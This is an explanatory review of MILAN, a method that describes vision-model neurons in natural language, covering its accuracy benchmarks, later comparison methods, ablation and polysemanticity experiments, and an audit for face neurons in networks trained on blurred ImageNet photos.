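# How MILAN's neuron descriptions were used to survey, audit and edit vision models

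## How MILAN describes a neuron, and how accurate the descriptions are

MILAN is a method that writes a short English description of what a single neuron in a vision model responds to. A vision model is a neural network that takes images as input, for example to sort photos into categories like "jeep" or "hermit crab". Neurons are the units that make up the network, and each one outputs a number, its activation, for every input. In a convolutional network, a common type of vision model, a neuron is one "channel", which outputs a separate number for each region of the image. Training determines what each neuron responds to, so researchers have to work it out afterwards.

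Describing neurons by hand is slow, since one network can contain hundreds of thousands of them. Older automatic methods such as NetDissect (2017) matched each neuron to an entry in a fixed list of concepts, so they could only find things somebody had thought to list. Evan Hernandez, then a graduate student at MIT, wanted a tool that could find things nobody had thought of. In MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems* (2022), he said the basic question was whether a model has learned something its maker "would not have expected it to know".

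Hernandez, Sarah Schwettmann, David Bau, Teona Bagashvili, Antonio Torralba and Jacob Andreas introduced MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). They used its descriptions to survey which kinds of features a network contains and which ones matter, to look for face detectors in models trained on photos with blurred faces, and to remove neurons that respond to misleading text. These uses all depend on the descriptions being roughly accurate.

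### From images to a sentence

MILAN stands for "mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons". It runs thousands of images through the network and records the neuron's activation on each region. It keeps the 15 images with the highest activations and marks the regions in them where the activation exceeds the 99th percentile for that neuron. These 15 images with their marked regions are the neuron's exemplar set. For example, one neuron in a scene classifier had an exemplar set of grass patches near animals, and it did not activate on grass without animals. MILAN bases its description only on the exemplar set. It does not use images that activate the neuron weakly, or information about how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output.

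To turn exemplar sets into sentences, Hernandez and colleagues needed examples of people doing the same thing. They took seven networks: two versions each of AlexNet and ResNet152, which classify images, two of BigGAN, which generates them, and one of DINO, a vision transformer (a newer design than the convolutional network) that learned from images without labels. Within each pair, one network had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos of objects, and the other on Places365, a collection of scenes. For about 20,000 neurons they showed the exemplar set to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid piecework, and asked each for one sentence covering everything inside the highlighted regions. The workers had to pass a short test first. A description took them about 30 seconds and paid 8 cents. The resulting dataset of about 60,000 descriptions is called MILANNOTATIONS. (Hernandez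 and colleagues' project page gives 17,000 neurons, but the network-by-network counts in the paper add up to 20,272.)

Hernandez and colleagues then trained two models on this dataset. The first, a captioning model, estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person would describe an exemplar set E with the sentence d. They adapted it from Show, Attend and Tell, a 2015 model for captioning single photos, so that it takes in all 15 images at once and gives most weight to the marked regions. The second, a language model, estimates p(d) without using the images. This is the probability that a person would describe a neuron with the sentence d, regardless of which neuron it is.

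The reason for having both is that captioning models favour safe answers. As Hernandez told MIT News, an image classifier has a great many neurons that detect dogs, so "dog" may be accurate for all of them and tell you very little about any one. MILAN therefore looks for a description with high pointwise mutual information, which measures how much likelier the description is given this neuron's exemplar set than it is for neurons in general. In its pure form that is log p(d|E) − log p(d). Used directly, the formula produces garbled English, because it penalises common words such as "the". So Hernandez and colleagues turned the second term down to a fifth of its strength:

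score(d) = log p(d|E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

MILAN also chooses each neuron's description from only 50 candidates. The captioning model builds these word by word, keeping the 50 most probable partial sentences at each step (beam search), and the formula then reranks the final 50. MILAN can choose a very specific description only if the captioning model already ranked it among those 50.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the exemplar set shows the left ears of various dogs. The captioning model gives "dogs" a probability of 0.20 and "left ears of dogs" 0.10, so plain captioning picks "dogs". Across neurons in general, the description "dogs" has a probability of 0.10 and "left ears of dogs" 0.001. With natural logarithms, the weighted score is −1.15 for "dogs" and −0.92 for "left ears of dogs", so MILAN picks the more specific description. With a weight below about 0.15, "dogs" would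 still have scored higher.

### The accuracy tests of 2022

Hernandez and colleagues first tested MILAN by training it on the human descriptions for all but one network and having it describe the neurons of the remaining network. They compared its descriptions with the human ones using BERTScore, which is higher when two sentences are closer in meaning. They also scored three other methods: NetDissect; Compositional Explanations, which joins listed concepts with "and", "or" and "not"; and their own captioning model without the reranking. The last column shows how closely the human annotators agreed with one another.

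| Network left out | MILAN | Captioning only | NetDissect | Compositional Explanations | Human with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .38 | .34 | .24 | .01 | .25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .37 | .31 | .21 | .02 | .27 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | .35 | .27 | .25 | .01 | .21 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | .31 | .30 | .22 | .03 | .17 |

MILAN came first on all four. Reranking added between .01 and .08, but most of the score comes from the captioning model. MILAN also generalized to kinds of network it hadn't been trained on. It scored .34 on the DINO transformer after training only on convolutional networks, and its weakest transfer, from image generators to classifiers, still scored .27.

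The human column shows that people's descriptions matched each other less closely than MILAN's matched theirs. Over all seven networks, the human figure ran from .17 to .27. This doesn't show that MILAN describes neurons better than a person does, because people can describe the same neuron sensibly in different words. For one AlexNet neuron, the three workers wrote sensible descriptions with few words in common: "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". MILAN's descriptions are shorter than people's, at 2.7 words on average against 4.5, and use about 1,000 different words against 4,600. A short, plain phrase probably overlaps a little with each person's description.

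MILAN's errors were of a few recognisable kinds. Some descriptions named the wrong thing, such as "noodle dishes" for a neuron that a person described as responding to "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". Some were too vague, such as "similar color patterns" instead of "sea life". Others described the surroundings instead of the marked region, such as "athletes" where the highlighted part of each picture was the crowd. MILAN also tends to give incomplete descriptions of polysemantic neurons, which respond to unlike things. For a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes.

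Hernandez and colleagues presented these tests mainly as a sanity check on the two learned models, and said that the tests were not direct evidence that MILAN is reliable as a tool.

### The trouble with the top 15 images

The 2022 scores measure agreement with human annotators, who worked from the same 15 images of each neuron as MILAN. If those images misrepresent the neuron, the annotators and MILAN will make the same mistake, and the score will not show it.

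Fifteen images also show very little of what a neuron does. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for neuron descriptions, generated its descriptions from 50,000 images per network, and 15 images are 0.03 per cent of that. Suppose a neuron responds very strongly to German shepherds, fairly strongly to all other dogs and a little to wolves. Its exemplar set might contain only German shepherds, and "German shepherds" would then describe the exemplar set perfectly but the neuron poorly.

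Checking a description against the top images has the opposite weakness, because it accepts descriptions that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron activates on the first three. If you check only whether the description fits those three, "pets" gets a perfect score, but so does "animals". The error is visible only in the other three images, which show animals but don't activate the neuron. If you instead check only whether the neuron activates on images that fit the description, you accept descriptions that are too narrow, and "dogs" gets a perfect score although it misses the cat. A sound measure has to penalise both errors. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tried 18 measures, and five passed their basic checks, including the ordinary correlation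 between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described thing across all images.

### How MILAN fares in later tests

MILAN does badly by that stricter measure. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods that give each neuron a single concept. Each method was scored by the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of its concept, where 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. On a late layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, MILAN scored 0.092, NetDissect 0.124, and the best method, Linear Explanations, 0.241. On a late layer of a vision transformer, the scores were 0.019, 0.034 and 0.297 respectively. MILAN thus scored lower than NetDissect on both networks, though it had beaten NetDissect comfortably in 2022.

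The transformer result is not a fair test of MILAN. MILAN needs a separate number from a neuron for each region of an image so that it can mark the regions that matter. In the transformer layer that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, each neuron gives only one relevant number for the whole image. They copied that number to every position so that MILAN would run, which left it with no regions to pick out. They acknowledged that this is not MILAN's intended use and may explain part of its poor performance.

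That problem does not affect the ResNet-50 result, which has a smaller weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, an image-recognition model, to judge whether each image contained the described concept. The winning method, Linear Explanations, had used the same model to produce its descriptions, which could have given it an advantage. However, it won again when people judged the five best methods. MILAN had not scored well enough to be included in that round, so there is no human-judged correlation for it.

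Even the highest-scoring method's correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation, and MILAN's 0.092 accounts for less than 1 per cent. Single phrases may be a poor way to describe what most neurons do.

The year before, Kopf and colleagues had fed each description to an image generator and compared the neuron's activation on the generated pictures with its activation on ordinary photos. Their main score is the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than an ordinary photo does, so a meaningless description should score about 0.5. Across six networks, with 50 neurons from each, MILAN's average scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.65. CLIP-Dissect, which picks its descriptions from a list of common words and dataset labels, averaged between 0.78 and 0.95.

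Some of that gap may come from the test itself. MILAN often produced phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing", which give an image generator little indication of what to draw. A correct description of a neuron that responds to white areas could therefore score badly. Kopf and colleagues replied that a good description should be easy for people to understand, which is a fair answer for "nothing" but a weaker one for "white areas".

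MILAN was still being used as a baseline in 2026. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, also generated pictures from descriptions and counted how many pushed the neuron's activation into the top 1 per cent of its usual range. On ResNet-50, 46.1 per cent did so for MILAN and 86.3 per cent for their own method, SIEVE. SIEVE skips neurons that have no clear preference, sorts each remaining neuron's top images into groups, describes each group separately, and then discards descriptions that do poorly on the same picture test. Without those steps it scored 45.6 per cent, slightly below MILAN. Most of SIEVE's lead therefore comes from these steps, which could also be applied to MILAN's output.

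That 46 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 0.44 that Kopf and colleagues reported for what appears to be the same layer of the same kind of network. If 46 per cent of the generated pictures beat 99 per cent of ordinary photos, generated pictures should win at least 45.6 per cent of all comparisons, even if the rest lost every time. If the rest behaved like ordinary photos, the figure would be about 70 per cent. The choice of neurons or the wording given to the image generator might explain the difference. Either way, the absolute numbers are less trustworthy than the ranking, in which MILAN is repeatedly at or near the bottom.

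Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues' *LINE* (2026) currently has the highest score on the CoSy test, averaging 0.95 over six networks. LINE has a language model propose a description, generates pictures from it, measures how strongly the neuron activates on them, and gives the result to the language model so it can try again, for ten rounds. This comes close to optimising for the test itself. On real photos, LINE had the best correlation overall, but an older method beat it on both of the networks trained on scenes. Zaigrajew and colleagues left MILAN out of their main comparison, but criticised its descriptions as too narrow to capture broad concepts. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint about "similar patterns". Both complaints seem right, since MILAN wrote both "noodle dishes" and "similar color patterns".

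### What MILAN's authors made of its limits

In the impact statement of the 2022 paper, Hernandez and colleagues called MILAN's descriptions "partial" and potentially "noisy" accounts of what a neuron does, based on a fixed number of representative images. They warned that the human annotations might contain errors and that the captioning model might behave unexpectedly on material far from its training data. They intended MILAN to complement formal verification and careful review by human experts, not replace them.

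Two years later, four of the six researchers behind MILAN, including Hernandez, were blunter. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) judged the automatic description methods of the time, including MILAN, to be "useful almost exclusively as tools for hypothesis generation". They argued that such methods use a limited set of inputs and are often imprecise. On this view, a MILAN description is a guess about a neuron, and somebody still has to test it.

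Their own proposal, MAIA, is an agent that does some of the testing. It combines a model that handles text and images (GPT-4V in the original version) with tools that the model can call by writing short programs. To describe a neuron, MAIA usually starts with the 15 top images, as MILAN does. It then forms a hypothesis and makes new images to test it. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, for example, MAIA can generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, or edit the tie out of a photo, and measure how the neuron's activation changes. It repeats this process until it settles on a description.

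Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN on 85 artificial neurons that they had built to respond to known concepts, so each neuron had a correct description. Human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73 per cent of the time. They preferred descriptions by human experts with the same tools as MAIA to MILAN's 83 per cent of the time. The concepts came from MILANNOTATIONS, MILAN's training data, which should if anything have helped MILAN. MAIA's descriptions also predicted the activations of real neurons better than MILAN's in all three networks tested.

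It is less clear whether MAIA's experiments are worth the extra time and money. In the correlation test of Oikarinen and colleagues, MAIA scored 0.140 on ResNet-50, better than MILAN's 0.092 but behind the 0.190 of CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments. They suspected that MAIA, too, concentrates on the strongest activations, and that its quality varies a lot from one neuron to the next. They ran MAIA with GPT-4o, and an agent built on a late-2026 model might well do better. MILAN took about an hour to describe all 2,048 neurons in that layer. MAIA would take an estimated 255 hours, and its descriptions of just 100 neurons cost about $65. *AnyBottle* (2026) concludes that an agent like MAIA is too expensive for thousands of units but affordable once a cheaper step has narrowed them down to a handful.

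Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA also needed human steering to keep it from showing confirmation bias or drawing conclusions from a few images.

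## Which kinds of features networks contain, and which ones matter

A survey of a network counts descriptions over hundreds or thousands of neurons, so scattered mistakes change the totals very little, though mistakes in the same direction would still skew them. Hernandez and colleagues compared which features networks contain using the human descriptions of seven networks in MILANNOTATIONS. They measured which features matter in an experiment on another network, ResNet18, with descriptions generated by MILAN.

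### Parts of speech across seven networks

Hernandez and colleagues sorted neurons by the parts of speech in their descriptions. An adjective usually names an attribute ("red objects"), a preposition often expresses a relation ("the area on top of the line"), and a noun names an object ("headlights"). This method is imprecise. "Red objects" contains a noun although the neuron doesn't detect any particular object, and the "of" in "the legs of animals" marks a part of something, not a position. Adjectives are probably the most reliable guide.

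The table shows adjectives as a percentage of all the words people wrote, and lists the layers in the order each network computes them.

| Network | Adjectives, first layer to last (%) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 24.3, 19.4, 16.4, 11.9, 10.2 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 26.8, 26.0, 24.8, 19.9, 17.6 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 11.8, 10.5, 12.7, 10.9, 8.6 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 11.1, 9.4, 8.3, 6.7, 5.5 |
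| BigGAN, ImageNet | 7.8, 9.4, 12.3, 14.3, 18.0, 22.8 |
| BigGAN, Places365 | 5.4, 6.1, 8.1, 7.6, 9.3, 13.5 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 12.7, 9.1, 6.2, 6.2, 4.4, 5.5, 8.2, 6.4, 7.0, 6.3, 9.3, 7.5 |

In both AlexNet and BigGAN, people used the most adjectives to describe the layers closest to the image. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the share of adjectives falls from 24.3 to 10.2 per cent between the early and late layers, while the share of nouns rises from 37.5 to 46.0 per cent. This fits the usual picture of an image classifier, in which early layers detect colours and edges and later layers combine them into objects. BigGAN generates images, so its last layer is the one closest to the pixels, and the share of adjectives rises from 7.8 to 22.8 per cent in the version trained on ImageNet.

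The other networks fit less well. ResNet152 trained on Places365 shows a steady but smaller fall. The ImageNet version goes up and down and ends only about three points below where it began. DINO drops over its first five layers and then partly recovers. Even BigGAN fits only half of the pattern, because the share of nouns in its ImageNet version hardly changes, from 52.4 per cent in the first layer to 53.6 per cent in the last.

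People also used about twice as many adjectives to describe AlexNet's first layer as ResNet152's, though both layers work directly on pixels. Either the two layers detect quite different things, or people's choice of words depends on something besides the kind of feature. The comparison therefore supports a clear tendency in AlexNet and BigGAN, but gives only weak evidence of one in the other networks.

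### Removing neurons from ResNet18

For the importance test, Hernandez and colleagues had MILAN describe 1,024 neurons in a ResNet18 that classifies ImageNet photos. The neurons came from the first convolutional layer and the four groups of layers after it. The researchers scored each description on seven criteria. Four are counts of nouns, verbs, prepositions and adjectives. The other three are the description's length, the depth of its grammatical tree (roughly, how many phrases sit inside other phrases), and the largest difference in meaning between any two of its words. To measure that difference, software represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and calculates the distance between the lists. "Vases and fossils", an example from MIT News, would score high on this last criterion.

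For each criterion, they ranked the neurons by score and ablated the top 2 per cent, about 20 neurons, by setting their output to zero. They measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet's validation photos, then ablated the next 2 per cent and measured again, and so on. They also ran five trials in which they ablated neurons in random order. If accuracy falls faster than in the random trials, the neurons at the top of the ranking matter more than average.

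When Hernandez and colleagues switched off neurons starting with those whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions, accuracy fell faster than when they switched off neurons in random order. It fell more slowly than in random order when they started with neurons whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words. They concluded that neurons for attributes and relations are relatively important to the network, and that neurons that each respond to dissimilar concepts are less important.

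"Important" here means important for average accuracy over ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A neuron that looks unimportant on average could still be essential for a few categories. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single neuron from an AlexNet trained on scenes barely changes overall accuracy. But for more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron makes at least one category lose over 10 per cent of its accuracy, and the largest loss is 50 per cent. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls, for example, reduces accuracy on "waterfall", "fountain" and "hot spring".

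### Feature type or layer?

The larger problem is that the criteria also sort neurons by layer. In ResNet18, Hernandez and colleagues found neurons described with adjectives mostly in early layers, those described with prepositions mostly in the middle, and those whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words mostly in late layers. These layers differ in size, with 64 neurons in the first and 64, 128, 256 and 512 in the four groups after it.

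Suppose, as an extreme case, that the first 20 neurons in the adjective ranking were all in the first layer. Ablating them would destroy nearly a third of the information that every later layer depends on. A random 20 would include about one neuron from the first layer and ten from the last group, or only 2 per cent of that group's neurons. Ablating in adjective order could therefore do far more damage than ablating at random, even if adjectives had nothing to do with importance. The same reasoning could explain why ablating neurons whose descriptions contain dissimilar words does little harm, since that order starts in the last group, which is also the largest.

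Layers can differ this much. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing the same share of neurons from one layer at a time hurt the VGG-19 classifier far more in some layers than in others. The pattern surprised the researchers, who had expected the upper layers to matter most. So you would have to measure how fragile each of ResNet18's layers is rather than guess.

A natural control would match the random trials by layer, ablating one random neuron from the same layer for every adjective neuron ablated. Hernandez and colleagues describe only random orders, with no matching by layer. Without that control, the experiment can't establish whether adjective neurons matter more than object neurons in the same layers.

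MILAN's wording adds a smaller difficulty. In the 2022 accuracy tests, adjectives made up 19.8 per cent of MILAN's words, against 9.4 per cent of people's. Some of that difference comes from the training data. After training only on descriptions of AlexNet, MILAN used 21.0 per cent adjectives for the neurons of ResNet152, where people never exceeded 12.7 per cent in any layer. MILAN also sometimes repeats phrases. It described one DINO neuron as "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on", which would count as three prepositions. In the ResNet18 experiment, Hernandez and colleagues chose one of the first ten adjective neurons ablated as an illustration, and its description was garbled.

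However, random errors of this kind should make every ranking behave more like a random one. The gaps appeared anyway, so the wording of MILAN's descriptions does carry some information about which neurons ResNet18 depends on. That may be only because the wording differs by layer, in which case ranking the neurons by layer number would have worked about as well.

### Mixed neurons and the pasted vehicle

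Hernandez and colleagues treat words with very different meanings in a neuron's description as a sign that the neuron is mixed, or polysemantic. The MILAN project page shows an example, a ResNet neuron that responds to both birds and poles. This test errs in both directions. It wrongly flags descriptions like "grass near animals", which contains unlike words but describes a single kind of scene. It also misses mixed neurons when MILAN leaves out half of what they respond to, as it did when it omitted cupcakes from its description of the dog-face neuron.

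They also looked for evidence that mixed neurons make a network easier to fool. They picked a ResNet18 neuron whose description mentioned both animals and vehicles. It feeds directly into the output layer and strongly affects the categories "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". They chose photos that contained neither animals nor vehicles and crudely pasted in an object cut from another photo. When the object was a military vehicle, the network answered "amphibian". They took "amphibian" to be an animal category unrelated to the pasted object, and saw the answer as a sign that the neuron had led the network from vehicles to animals.

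That reading seems mistaken. ImageNet's full name for the category is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", and it contains vehicles that travel on both land and water. Frogs and salamanders have their own categories, such as "tree frog" and "axolotl". So "amphibian" is a nearly correct answer for a military vehicle. The neuron still looks mixed, since a hermit crab has little in common with a jeep, but the evidence would have been much better if pasting in a vehicle had produced the answer "hermit crab". Ablating the neuron and repeating the test would also help, because another neuron might be responsible for the answer.

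In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) show more convincingly that one neuron can hold two separate features. A neuron near the end of ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They traced which neurons in the previous layer drive it for each kind of photo and found two largely different groups. They then replaced the neuron with two new ones, cutting the connections from a different group in each. A third new neuron corrects for anything counted twice, so that the network's output stays the same.

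They did this for every neuron in the layer that met their definition of mixed. On average, one new neuron showed 114 per cent of the original activation for its own concept and −9 per cent for the other. Its partner showed 125 per cent and −21 per cent. The method detects mixing only between ImageNet categories, and so far it splits a neuron into only two.

Mixed neurons may be unusually common in ResNet18, the network that Hernandez and colleagues tested. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used automatic measures, which correlated with people's judgments at above 0.74, to compare popular ImageNet networks. Narrow networks such as ResNet18 had more mixed neurons, probably because they have fewer neurons to divide among their features. Neurons in vision transformers were less clear than those in ResNets. Results about mixed neurons in ResNet18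 may not hold for wider networks or transformers.

There is also some evidence that mixed neurons sit in late layers. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) clustered the image patches that most activate each ResNet-50 neuron and scored how distinct the clusters were. The median neuron in the last block scored higher than three quarters of the neurons in the block before it. I would not put much weight on the size of that gap, because the score rewards clusters that match ImageNet's categories, which probably favours late layers. The ranking of neurons is also unstable, since the rankings from 40 patches and the original 50 correlated at only about 0.42.

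### Counting features instead of neurons

If one neuron can hold two features, we can't count a network's features by counting its neurons. The most popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of one layer. It learns a set of features, usually more than the layer has neurons, and has to reconstruct the layer's activations using only a few of them at a time. This constraint tends to put dissimilar things into separate features.

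Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They scored each feature by how similar its activating images are to one another. Even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had neurons, about 90 per cent of its features scored better than the original neurons. People shown the top images of two features picked the higher-scoring one as more focused in 79 per cent of cases. At the preferred setting, the autoencoder reproduced only 66.8 per cent of the variation in the layer's activations, so a survey of its features would miss about a third of that variation.

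Vision also seems harder than language for this method. Using a similar score, *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports 0.492 for visual features and 0.869 for language features in the same layer of a model that handles both.

An autoencoder doesn't produce a fixed set of features to count either. The researcher chooses how many features it has, and a concept can split across several features or merge with another. For example, "striped belly" on a bird might become one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched features to concepts that people had labelled in photos, allowing several features per concept. They then made pairs of images that differed in a single attribute, such as a plain or a striped belly,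 and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. Longer lists of features matched the labels better but often responded less reliably to the change, and lists of moderate length gave the best compromise.

It is also unclear how to judge the quality of a list of features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared the standard measures for vision autoencoders, including the similarity score that Pach and colleagues used. They added a test in which a language model reads a feature's description and predicts where in an image the feature will activate. The standard measures did not agree with one another or with this test, so which autoencoder looks best may depend on the measure used.

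Better units would still need better descriptions. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes an alternative to top-activating images. The researchers give a vision-language model a blank white image, turn up a single feature inside its vision component, and have the model describe what it detects. The description reflects the feature's effect on the rest of the model, which MILAN's exemplar sets leave out.

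Raw totals of adjective neurons or mixed neurons depend on how a network happens to pack its features into neurons, and totals of autoencoder features depend on a setting the researcher picks. A more useful count would cover only the features that a particular task needs. *AnyBottle* comes close to this. It starts from a large pool of autoencoder features and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the feature that best explains the part of the full model's answers that the current set does not. A near-duplicate of a chosen feature adds little, so it is unlikely to be chosen. On six image datasets and two text datasets, the method stayed close to the full model's accuracy while using fewer features than comparable methods, often only a few dozen.

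## Finding face neurons in models trained on blurred faces

For their second use of MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues searched for face neurons to learn whether image classifiers still learn to detect human faces when the faces in their training photos are blurred. The accuracy of each description matters more here than in a survey, because the search misses any face neuron with the wrong description.

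### The blurred photos

Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But people also appear in many of the other photos, walking huskies or drinking beer, and they may not know that their pictures are in a dataset any academic can download. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) blurred these people's faces to give them some privacy.

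The researchers ran Amazon's face detector over all 1,431,093 photos and paid workers on Mechanical Turk to correct its mistakes. They found 562,626 faces in 17 per cent of the photos. To estimate how many faces had been missed, two graduate students checked 1,000 photos from 20 categories where errors were likely. Ten were mammals, whose faces the detector might mistake for human ones, and ten were the categories with the most detected faces, such as volleyball. The students found 19 missed faces, all in the second group. At that rate, about 27,000 faces would have been missed in the whole dataset. The real number is probably much lower, because the categories were chosen for their difficulty, but it is unlikely to be zero.

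Yang and colleagues then trained 15 networks on the ordinary photos and again on the blurred ones, and tested each network on the kind of photo it had trained on. Blurring lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and by 1 point at most. Accuracy fell much more for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. For harmonicas and masks, the share of photos with the right answer among the network's top five guesses fell by almost 9 points. Networks may use faces to recognise these objects, though the blur often covers part of the object too.

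### The search

Hernandez and colleagues took 12 of the networks released by Yang and colleagues, all trained on photos with blurred faces. For comparison, they took networks of the same designs, trained on ordinary ImageNet photos, from the software library torchvision. They used MILAN to describe the same selection of neurons in both groups. They then picked out every neuron whose description contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth", and checked its exemplar set to see whether it responded to human faces. The exemplar sets contained only unblurred images, even for the networks trained on blurred ones.

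The search found 213 face neurons in the ordinary networks and 142 in those trained on blurred faces, a third fewer. The average fell from about 18 per network to 12.

Several of the 142 neurons seemed to prefer faces from particular groups. Hernandez and colleagues showed two examples, one that favoured female faces and one that favoured Asian faces. They described these preferences with varying confidence. In a caption, they wrote that the neurons "appear to" prefer such faces, though not exclusively. In the main text, they concluded that blurring does not prevent models from learning "highly specific features for these attributes". Speaking to MIT News, Hernandez described this as something "we hypothesize". The conference abstract describes the neurons as sensitive to "human faces", while in the abstract of his master's thesis, also called *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual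 Features*, Hernandez wrote of "protected categories like race and gender". The evidence supports the hypothesis, but not the firmer claims.

### What the counts can establish

A network trained only on blurred heads could still learn to detect them, for example as a skin-coloured oval with hair above and shoulders below. Clear heads also fit that pattern, and the exemplar sets contained only clear photos. A neuron that detected blurred heads would therefore have exemplars full of clear faces, and both MILAN and the human checkers would identify it as a face neuron. Showing the neuron the same photos with and without the blur would test this, since a neuron that detects eyes and mouths should respond much more strongly to the clear versions. Hernandez and colleagues describe no such comparison, so some of the 142 neurons may detect heads rather than facial features.

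Blurring also may not explain the whole drop from 213 to 142, because the two groups of networks came from different sources and may have differed in other ways. Yang and colleagues had also trained networks on unblurred photos with the same settings as the blurred ones, and these would have made a better comparison. They trained each network three times from different random starting points, so counting face neurons in all three would show how much the number varies by chance.

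The word search adds another uncertainty because nobody inspected the neurons it passed over. Human inspection removes only false hits, such as "dog noses". The search would miss the crowd neuron that MILAN described as "athletes", for example. If blurring makes face neurons less specific, so that MILAN more often calls them "people" or "hats", the search would miss more of them in the blurred networks, and part of the drop would come from the wording of MILAN's descriptions.

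Missing some face neurons doesn't undermine the claim that others exist, since this kind of search can only undercount them. But if the search had found none, an auditor couldn't conclude that the networks had learned nothing about faces. MILAN might have described the face neurons wrongly, or the network might have spread its information about faces over many neurons, none of which responds mainly to faces. The descriptions therefore can't show that a network lacks a feature, even though they can show that it has one. A better test for absence would be to train a small classifier on the activations of all the neurons and see whether it can identify the photos that contain faces. Even if it failed, a more powerful classifier might succeed.

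The apparent preference for women's faces could be due to chance. If half of the clear faces in the photos belong to women, a neuron with no preference would still have at least 12 women among its 15 images about 1.8 per cent of the time, so you would expect two or three such neurons among the 142 face neurons. Chance is a weaker explanation for the neuron that favoured Asian faces, assuming that such faces are a minority in the photos. But ImageNet has a category for kimonos, for example, and a neuron that helps to recognise kimonos might favour the faces that appear above them. Showing each neuron a balanced set of faces, with similar clothing and backgrounds, would distinguish between these explanations.

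A neuron's response to faces also doesn't show that the network uses faces to classify images. Ablating the face neurons and measuring accuracy on masks and harmonicas could have tested this. A neuron that responds to faces in general, or even to women's faces, is also far from being able to identify anyone.

### Had the networks really never seen a face?

Hernandez told MIT News that it was surprising to find face neurons because "these models have never seen a human face before". This is slightly overstated, since the training images included hundreds of thousands of blurred faces and probably some unblurred ones that the annotators had missed.

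*Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) showed that Gaussian blur, the most common method of blurring faces, is partly reversible. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which spreads the detail out without destroying all of it. The paper's attack starts from random noise, blurs it with the same software, compares the result with the blurred photo, and adjusts the noise to bring the two closer. After 5,000 rounds, the adjusted image often resembles the original photo.

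They measured this on digits, because identifying real people would have been unethical, and included faces only as illustrations. At the blur strength Yang and colleagues used, reversing the blur raised the share of house-number digits that a digit-reading program read correctly from 57 to 84 per cent, and the share of handwritten digits from 48 to 80 per cent. The attacker has to know the exact blurring code, its settings and the blurred region, although datasets sometimes come with that code. A classifier doesn't reconstruct images this way during training, so the result shows that information about faces was available to the networks, but not that they learned from it.

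Another result from Yang and colleagues seems to support the audit. They took eight kinds of network already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on 5,000 headshots to recognise attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. The table gives the average scores out of 100, calculated from their results for the individual networks.

| Earlier training | Average score on face attributes |
|---|---|
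| None | 45.2 |
| Ordinary photos | 53.1 |
| Photos with blurred faces | 53.6 |
| Photos with faces covered by grey boxes | 53.8 |

On average, networks trained on blurred photos did as well as those trained on ordinary ones, as you might expect if both had learned about faces. Individual networks varied a lot, however. With blurring, AlexNet scored almost 5 points lower and ResNet-50 scored 8 points higher.

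But Yang and colleagues suggested that the networks learn only general low-level features from ImageNet and learn about faces from the headshots. The last row of the table fits that explanation, because a grey box removes everything inside it and the networks trained on those photos did just as well. The headshot test is therefore weak evidence about whether the networks trained on blurred faces contained face neurons before training on headshots.

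The grey-box networks would also be worth testing with MILAN. If they had about as many face neurons as the blurred networks, those neurons would be very unlikely to depend on information left in the blur. They might come from faces that were missed during obscuring, or from animal faces, which are common in ImageNet. If the grey-box networks had far fewer face neurons, the blur would be the likely source of those in the blurred networks.

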